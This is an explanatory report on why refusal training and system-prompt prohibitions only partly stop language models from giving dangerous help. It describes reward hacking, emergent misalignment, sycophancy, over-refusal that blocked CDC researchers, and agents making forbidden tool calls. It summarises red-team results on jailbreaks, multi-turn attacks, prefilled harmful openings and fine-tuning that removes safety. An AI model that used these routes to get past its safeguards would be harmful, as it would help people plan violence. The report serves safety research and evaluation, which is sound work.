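# Why extra training and explicit prohibitions only partly stop language models from giving dangerous help

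## What it means to patch a language model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. People use these models, through chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks such as writing computer code, answering medical questions and doing schoolwork. Some users ask for dangerous help, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers want the model to decline those requests and answer the rest. When they find it giving dangerous help, they usually train it further on corrected examples or add a written instruction that forbids the behaviour. Either measure is a patch, meaning a targeted change that aims to stop one observed unwanted behaviour.

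Patches usually reduce an unwanted behaviour but seldom remove it. The same fault may reappear later or in other requests, or a different fault may get worse. Researchers call this the whack-a-mole effect, after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. Understanding it requires knowing how developers shape a model's behaviour and which part of that process a patch changes.

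### How developers make a chat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a language model into stages. The largest is pretraining, in which developers feed an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a network of simple connected units. The network predicts what comes next in the text, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths, called weights, store everything the model retains from training.

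Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given a question about poisons, it might produce an answer, more questions or an argument between strangers, depending on what tends to follow such a question online. *Desired behaviors* quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who attributed the problem to the training objective, because predicting "the next token on a webpage" (a token is a word or part of one) is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

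Developers narrow the mismatch with fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat model, these examples, called demonstrations, are conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer would like. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Refusal training uses fine-tuning, RL or both to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

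Once the model is in use, the developer can also place a system prompt before the user's messages, giving the model standing instructions on matters such as tone or forbidden subjects. Many products add filters that block harmful requests or answers. A filter can keep an answer from the user without changing what the model tends to write, so this report treats it as a separate safeguard rather than a patch.

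### Refusal is a learned tendency

At each step, a chat model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Refusal training raises the probability of a refusal after certain kinds of request, but the model still contains no rule of the form "if the request is harmful, decline".

That tendency can be very strong. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined seven models and found that a simple measurement of a model's internal state, taken just before it began its reply, almost perfectly predicted whether its most probable reply would be a refusal. The refusals were also nearly uniform. In one model, 87 of 91 opened with the same few words of apology. However, at a temperature of 2, which is far more random than most products allow, 43% of the replies to requests that the model would normally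 refuse departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal opening. Departing from the usual opening is not the same as giving harmful help, but it shows that the usual refusal is only the most likely reply.

Models also waver somewhat between refusing and answering under ordinary settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random choices). Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies fell into more than one category. Replies varied most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the boundary of harm is unclear, and were far more consistent for the 15 requests about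 self-harm. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates may not apply to larger models.

Researchers have also not found a single internal control for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found a different direction, or pattern of internal activity, for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible tasks. The directions shared a core, in that pushing the model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. But removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. A developer who wants more refusals therefore has to shift the model's probabilities across a very large range of requests, most of which nobody has written down.

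### What each kind of patch changes

Further training changes the weights. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tried this on models that cheated in multiple-choice tests by following misleading hints in the question. The training data were 1,000 questions with such hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the true answer. They then measured how often a hint led the model to choose the wrong option on questions it answered correctly without one. In one model the rate fell from 70.3% to 5.9%.

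This kind of change is present wherever the weights are used, whatever the system prompt. It is harder to know which requests it affects. Training supplies examples, and the model's behaviour on all other requests depends on how it generalises from them. When a request is unlike the training examples, or out of distribution, the developer has no direct assurance that the patch applies.

An added instruction changes the context, the text the model processes before it replies, but not the weights. The old tendency is still there if someone removes the instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the same weights with no system prompt and with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat service. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. The share of acceptable requests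 that the model wrongly refused also rose, from zero to 0.34%.

Adding a whole system prompt, rather than a single prohibition, cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, roughly an elevenfold drop without any retraining. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still included procedural detail. Even so, a business that builds on the model without that prompt starts from the 5.33% failure rate.

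OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company used both kinds of patch. Its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to RL for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded outputs that mentioned such creatures. It removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a way for users to remove the instruction if they wanted the creatures back, which implies that the weights still carried the habit.

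### Stated and learned objectives

The goblins also illustrate the difference between a stated objective and a learned one, which matters for more serious faults. A stated objective is the behaviour set out in the developer's rules, specification or instructions. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude towards a published document that it calls a constitution. A learned objective is the pattern of behaviour that training produced, as shown by what the model does in new situations. "Objective" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the model has wishes or intentions.

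OpenAI said it wanted a playful style for users who chose the Nerdy personality, and the training reward applied only to that personality. Training also made the model mention goblins more often, including for other users. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality's prompt as in samples with it.

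Reward hacking means getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model makes the tests pass without solving the task. How often models game tests varies widely with the task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) recorded rates from 2.5% to 77.5% on nine ambiguous programming problems.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault so that they can study it, much as biologists use fruit flies. The hint-following model from He and colleagues is an example. Because the researchers installed the fault, they know what it is and can measure how much of it a patch removes. But an installed fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises in ordinary training.

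Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions, up from 0% before the fine-tuning.

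### Four outcomes that "whack-a-mole" lumps together

People use "whack-a-mole" for at least four outcomes of a patch. These outcomes have different causes, and a developer needs a different test to detect each one.

In the simplest case, a patch misses some requests, and the behaviour continues for those requests rather than stopping and later returning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or dividing it into smaller steps. Testing the same, unchanged model on a wider range of requests would reveal the gap.

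Sometimes a patch works at first, but the behaviour partly returns after later training, even when that training is unrelated to the fault. In a study by He and colleagues, a patched model followed misleading hints 5.9% of the time. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose to 11.1%, still far below the original 70.3%. A test run right after the patch could not have predicted this rise, so catching it requires repeating the test after each round of training.

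A behaviour can also persist but appear only in response to a cue. The model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern after several common remedies. Testers have to include the cue in their prompts, so they have to guess what it is.

Finally, patching one behaviour may make another more common. *Beacon* (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. One small model often made errors when a question was framed emotionally, so the researchers added an instruction targeting that fault. Accuracy fell from 88% to 78.67%. Emotional framing still caused most of the errors, but the other 31.25% were of a kind the baseline had not shown, labelled "tone penalty", which a test for the original fault alone would have missed.

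The next section covers how much dangerous help models still give, including in a 2026 government test of chatbots. The four sections after it discuss these outcomes in the order given here.

### A worked example of coverage

Simple arithmetic shows how a patch that misses some requests can look better in testing than in use. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests. A patch cuts this to 1% for the requests it covers and leaves the others at 20%. The overall rate is then

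overall rate = (share covered × 1%) + (share not covered × 20%).

If the patch covers 90% of the requests in the developer's test but only 60% of those that real users send, the test overstates the patch's real coverage by 30 percentage points.

| | Covered requests | Uncovered requests | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 90% × 1% = 0.9% | 10% × 20% = 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Real use | 60% × 1% = 0.6% | 40% × 20% = 8.0% | 8.6% |

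The developer measures a harmful response rate of 2.9%, but the rate in real use is 8.6%, about three times as high, even though the test contained no error. Nearly all of the remaining harm comes from requests the patch doesn't cover. Making the patch perfect on the requests it already covers would lower the real rate only to 8.0%. Extending it to 90% of real requests would lower the rate to 2.9%.

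The percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect a gap in this direction. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests often used as tests, and found them full of blunt, self-incriminating phrases that even unskilled wrongdoers seldom use. Larsen took requests from the same two collections and found that models responded somewhat more consistently when a request contained an obviously dangerous word, though the correlation was weak. A test full of such words may therefore contain many of the requests that refusal training handles best.

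The example also assumes that a patch has no effect on requests it does not cover, which is probably unrealistic, because training often generalises to neighbouring requests. If the patch halved the rate of harmful answers to uncovered requests, the rate in real use would be 4.6%. A patch could also make the answers to uncovered requests worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analysed classifiers that rely on misleading shortcuts, such as the background of a picture, and repairs that remove only some of those shortcuts. In a simplified mathematical model, wider coverage never lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of cases, but it could lower accuracy for other groups. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same pattern. Chat models are a different kind of system, so whether this happens in them would need to be tested. If a patch raised the rate for uncovered requests from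 20% to 25%, the developer's test would show 3.4%, still a large apparent improvement, while the rate in real use would be 10.6%.

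## How much dangerous help still gets through

The percentages in the worked example were invented, but during 2026 several organisations outside the AI companies published real tests of how often chatbots and their models give dangerous help. The failure rates ranged from about 2% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between products. The rest arose because the testers asked for different things, differed in how persistently they pressed, and did not all test the same layers of protection.

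### What determined investigators obtained

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested what a persistent user could get from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These were the four most used platforms as of April 2026. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

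Each of the four platforms produced a plan with a method and specific targets in under 12 hours. All four also applied safeguards, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common.

GAO then checked what it could safely verify in the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the plans contained mistakes. In one case roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but is concerned that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

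According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. The result shows that all four platforms can fail under pressure, but it does not provide a failure rate or a ranking.

### What chatbots gave when asked more directly

An earlier study needed much less effort. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, ran it with CNN and published it in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, in November and December 2025 researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and gave ten chatbots 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's violent intent, so the chatbots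 had grounds to refuse. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, or about 72 per chatbot.

About 75% of the responses gave what the Center called "actionable assistance", and 12% discouraged violence. The rates varied widely between chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Each chatbot gave 72 responses, so the difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is only about two responses and means little, but both differ from Claude by far too much for chance to explain.

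Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center, blamed the failures on a lack of corporate will rather than on technical limits. The results partly support him, because two products refused most of these requests in late 2025, and the others could probably have refused many more than they did. But Claude, which had the best result in that test, was one of the four platforms that gave GAO a usable plan a few months later, so doing well in one test didn't guarantee that a model would refuse a more determined tester.

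The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a larger test at the United Nations in July. *Guardrails Under Test* reports the pilot run, in which graders assessed nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Every prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no retry after a refusal. The graders also compared the responses with what a competent person could find through equivalent web searches in a similar time. About a third of the responses went further than such searches and would have been really useful to someone building a weapon or preparing to kill many people. This makes GAO's remark that its information was not new less reassuring. However, the sample included two models whose refusal training someone had deliberately removed, which raises the average somewhat.

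In the pilot, models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and some kinds of planning, which suggests that refusal training works best on the requests developers expected. Changing the context around a request, but not its technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. In another 15% of all responses, the model opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the full content. A grader who looked only for the usual opening words of a refusal would have counted many of those responses as safe.

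### How persistence changes the rate

Security researchers at the networking company Cisco sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from five companies (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks on the same models, in which the attacker can adapt to the model's replies. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim.

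| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

For most of these models, a low score on single prompts was a poor predictor of how they would do in a conversation. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold from single prompts to conversations. The rates for Amazon's models fell, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 despite failing a third of the single prompts. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of persistence. Still, a developer who runs only one of the tests can badly misjudge a model.

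Even the lowest rate in the right-hand column offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt succeeded independently at Nova 2 Lite's rate of 7.89%, ten attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success, and 25 would give 87%. Real attempts are not independent. Larsen's repeated trials suggest that a model usually replies in much the same way when someone simply repeats a request, which would make the true figure lower. A person who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, unless the company suspends the account first. Still, the calculation shows how a model can refuse more than nine attacks in ten and fail against an investigator who has 12 hours.

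The Cisco rates also cover hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as well as weapons, so they don't measure help with violence alone. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts. In the multi-turn test, attack success ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for requests about murder, but each category had fewer than 80 attacks across all the models combined. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* blurs this by putting the 88% figure, which covers every topic in the test, in a headline about biological weapons.

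### Testing a model and testing a product

In a chat product, the model is only one of several safeguards against a harmful answer. A filter may block the user's message before the model processes it. Otherwise, the model replies under the company's system prompt, and a second filter may remove the reply before the user sees it. Monitoring may later flag the conversation and lead the company to suspend the account. A tester who connects directly to the model through the company's programming interface may encounter few of these safeguards.

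Conley and Chang tested models in this second way, and they state that their results do not describe products with system prompts, content filters or other controls. GAO and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the products that the public uses. Product tests better show what a member of the public can obtain, but they are less useful for judging refusal training, because a filter may have blocked an answer and a harmful answer may have passed several controls. In GAO's tests, for example, a refusal could have come from the model, but an account suspension must have come from another part of the product.

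Safeguards added around a model can greatly reduce the dangerous help it gives. In Anthropic's tests, the consumer system prompt alone removed most of one model's failures. Snapchat's My AI may be another example. It refused most of the Center's requests and ChatGPT did not, although Gizmodo calls My AI a "ChatGPT wrapper", meaning a product built on OpenAI's technology. The two products may have run different versions of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

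Turning on reasoning, which has the model work through intermediate steps before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Users of an application built on that model would often have no way to know which setting its developer had chosen. Cisco concludes that companies also need protection outside the model. That follows from the results, though Cisco sells such a product.

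Model-only rates are still relevant to the public, because many businesses build their own applications on these models and may not add equivalent filters.

### What counts as dangerous help

The tests also use different thresholds for harm. GAO looked for a workable attack plan, while the Center counted any response that gave actionable assistance. The Elevate benchmark starts much earlier, with conversations that might draw someone towards violence. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of an international response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, used Elevate to test 11 chatbots.

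*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, explains the test method. The test's designers write messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and a panel of experts checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then converses with the chatbot, and judges score the replies against a rubric. In some conversations the user seeks information, and the chatbot should recognise when to decline or withhold part of the answer. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing the user further towards an extremist ideology.

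Many of these conversations have no obvious correct answer. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) asked Mackenzie Rice of the foundation how to tell someone on a path to violence from someone who is only venting. Rice said the experts and judges had disagreed about where harm begins, so a chatbot fails a conversation when a majority of judges fail it. A stricter or looser voting rule would change the failure rate even if the chatbots stayed the same.

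The table sets out the main differences between the tests.

| Test | What it tested | How hard the testers pressed | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 4 products | Up to 12 hours, working past refusals | A usable attack plan |
| *Killer Apps* | 10 products | Each combination tried twice | Actionable assistance |
| *Guardrails Under Test* | 27 models | One question, no follow-up | Help beyond a web search |
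| Conley and Chang | 15 models without product filters | Single prompts and adaptive conversations | The attacker's aim achieved, on many topics |
| Elevate | 11 chatbots | Simulated conversations | A majority of judges failing the conversation |

It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the Center's 75% and Cisco's 88% that one group of chatbots is safer than the other. Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable, because every model got the same requests and the same graders.

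### How the companies replied

Most of the companies said their systems had changed since the Center's study. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI, whose chatbot had encouraged violence in seven cases, pointed to its disclaimers that conversations are fictional, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

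Google gave GAO a similar answer in the autumn, saying that the testing had involved earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

The companies are right that each test describes systems at one moment, and they update those systems often. But GAO ran its tests after Google and OpenAI had introduced the models they cited in reply to the Center, and both companies' platforms still produced attack plans. GAO's investigators worked to get round the safeguards, so the newer models may well have refused the Center's more direct requests, but the companies' replies don't show that a newer model would withstand a determined tester.

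### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every message would give no dangerous help in any of these tests, but it would also be useless. Refusals that stop an attacker can also stop someone with a legitimate reason to ask. The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection carried by rodents.

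After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts involved. A blanket refusal would also have shut out researchers, who need much of the same biological knowledge to develop medicines and vaccines.

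## Why refusal training covers some requests and misses others

In these tests, models that refused a blunt request often complied once the tester changed the context of the request or kept pressing. How far refusals extend beyond the training examples depends on what those examples contain and which parts of the model's behaviour the training changes.

### What the training examples contain

Refusal training pairs each harmful request with a refusal as the preferred reply. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took roughly 10,000 harmful prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o write an explicit refusal to each. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful replies so that the model does not start refusing everything.

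Some training methods use both a reply the developer prefers and one the developer does not want. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred reply. Unlearning does the same and also lowers the probability of the unwanted reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in probability between the two replies, relative to the gap before training.

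In supervised fine-tuning, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a request *x* and a refusal made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on,

loss = −log P(*y*₁ | *x*) − log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − log P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

Each term penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the next token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it.

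The loss formula has no term for harm, so any pattern that separates the refused examples from the answered ones will produce a low loss. Jain and colleagues point out that a model should refuse to design a bomb but should help to design a cycle or recount the history of bombs. Neither "design" nor "bomb" alone determines whether to refuse, so the model has to respond to the combination. But if every harmful request in the training set is a short English question that states its purpose openly, refusing dangerous combinations only in such questions fits the examples exactly as well as refusing them in general. The two patterns differ only on requests outside the training set, where the algorithm never computes a loss.

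Reinforcement learning is somewhat less restrictive because a grader scores whatever the model writes instead of comparing it with one fixed refusal, but the requests still come from a set the developer chose.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Much of the later research builds on Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who proposed two reasons why refusal training can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round it.

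The first reason is known as competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and most prompts call for only one of these. A jailbreak can combine a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction that the model cannot easily follow while refusing. The model's helpfulness training then makes it more likely to comply, and its refusal training may be too weak to outweigh that.

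The other reason, mismatched generalisation, is that a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining covers many languages, formats and writing styles. Refusal examples are far fewer and less varied, and Jain and colleagues note that they are generally in English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that its refusal examples never included.

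This account has held up well as a description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists prompts in languages uncommon in the training data as a way past safeguards, and agents that use tools have since become a large new case of mismatched generalisation. The account is less useful for predicting how often an attack will work. Jain and colleagues built two kinds of competing-objectives attack in an artificial language and tried both on the same DPO-trained model. One succeeded 97.2% of the time and the other 31.5%. The account also does not identify which part of a reply refusal training changes, and later measurements showed that this matters a great deal.

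### Why training mostly changes the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then ran each pair through a base model and through the refusal-trained model built from it, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. At position *k* it is

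D(*k*) = Σ P_trained(*v*) × log [P_trained(*v*) / P_base(*v*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and both models have processed the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer.

For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, the divergence between the refusal-trained model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

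Other measurements in the same study support this. The refusal-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and the Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase. Qi and colleagues then made the base models, which had no refusal training, begin their replies with a stock refusal. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so refusal training has little to add beyond the opening.

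The refusal-trained Llama model gave no harmful replies under ordinary conditions. When the researchers started its replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% were harmful. With the first 40 tokens, 57.0% were.

Changing how an answer opens can leave the rest of it almost the same. Suppose a reply to a harmful request opens by either complying or refusing, and a reply that opens with a refusal never turns harmful.

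| | Base model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply opens by complying | 90% | 1% |
| Harmful answer follows that opening | 95% | 94% |
| Harmful answer overall | 85.5% | 0.94% |

The overall rate, the product of the two rows above it, falls about ninetyfold, and nearly all of the fall comes from the first row. The KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 2.22 for the choice of opening, more than 2,000 times the 0.001 for what follows a compliant opening. A developer who sends ordinary requests will measure a harmful rate below 1%, but if an unusual prompt or an unlucky random choice leads the model to open by complying, the chance of a harmful answer is 94%.

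The loss formula helps explain the pattern. Each training step adjusts the model's score for a token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. In the example, the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time, so the adjustment to the opening is proportional to 0.9. If the next words of the refusal already have a probability of 95% once the opening is in place, their adjustment is proportional to only 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a general version of this result, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that is strong at early positions and fades later.

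The training examples add to the problem because the people who write them have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning does not make up for these missing examples, Qi and colleagues explain, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples and trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training samples, the reply began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities, and its scores on general tests changed little. When the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same requests, the success rate of an attack that automatically searches for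 effective additions to a prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Training against a known attack generally makes the attack harder without preventing it. PEARL, covered in the next section, builds on the idea of shallow alignment.

Models still use stock openings, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* showed, but the shallow pattern may depend on how a model replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared a model trained to assess a request before answering it with an untrained version using the same format. The differences were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues tested models that answer immediately, so their measurements may not describe models that reason first.

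### What changes inside the network

To see how refusal training changes a model, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights after it. The difference was small. It acted strongly on the internal activity that harmful requests produced and had almost no effect on the activity from harmless ones, so the two kinds of request formed separate clusters inside the network.

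To test whether this change caused the refusals, the researchers increased or decreased it without further training. Increasing it made a supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on harmless requests.

Successful jailbreaks, by contrast, produced activity inside the network much like that produced by harmless requests, so the change hardly affected them. This was true both of attacks based on competing objectives and of those based on mismatched generalisation, even though the two have different origins.

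Most of this evidence comes from a small network trained on an artificial language, which let the researchers control which requests counted as unsafe. Llama-2 and Llama-3 models showed similar clusters. The analysis of jailbreaks covered only attacks that had worked, so it helps explain why those attacks succeeded but does not show how common such successes are.

Guo and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can weaken refusal training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training until it produced no harmful answers on a standard test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose to 59.6%. The next section discusses why this happens.

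Guo and colleagues converted the network's activity at each layer into scores for words typical of refusing and of complying. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that the network still represented the request as harmful but no longer turned that representation into a refusal, the step they call safety routing.

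The damaged model was easy to repair, which suggests it could still recognize harmful requests. Starting its replies with a fixed apology cut the rate of harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.12% without changing the weights. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, and so few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful.

They also found that copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. This result is weaker than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore most of the refusal wherever in the network the damage lay. The study also covered only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback.

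Together, the two studies suggest that to refuse a request, a network must represent it as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. The jailbreaks in Jain and colleagues' study seem not to have triggered the first step, while harmless fine-tuning disrupted the second. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites other work that separates recognising harm from carrying out a refusal. It also cites estimates that refusal depends on a small part of the network, such as 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama models, or 5% of neurons that account for over 90% of the effect. If those estimates are right, a small change to that part of the network could undo much of the refusal training.

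### Why refusals in chat may not carry over to tools

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as functions that search a database or send a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call in a fixed format, which other software carries out. Developers have mostly taught and tested refusal in conversation, where the model either gives a harmful answer or apologizes. A harmful tool call may look nothing like the answers that refusal training made less likely, so it can be out of distribution even when the request is familiar. A later section discusses Anthropic's related diagnosis of its own chat-only safety data.

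Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) built AgentHarm, an early test of harmful agent tasks, and found leading models "surprisingly compliant". In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's words and actions disagree. They gave six leading models simulated tools in areas such as finance, education and medicine, and recorded 17,420 interactions. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised, they found 219 cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final reply. In some of these the model may have looked up protected data and then declined to pass it on, which would still breach privacy, though less seriously than revealing the data.

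With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the jailbreak tests, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Most of Claude's lead came from using tools less, as it made no tool call in 74% of its interactions. In interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude did cause harm less often overall, but this does not show that it was much better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones.

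Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools, and gave them to five open models. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat |
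|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

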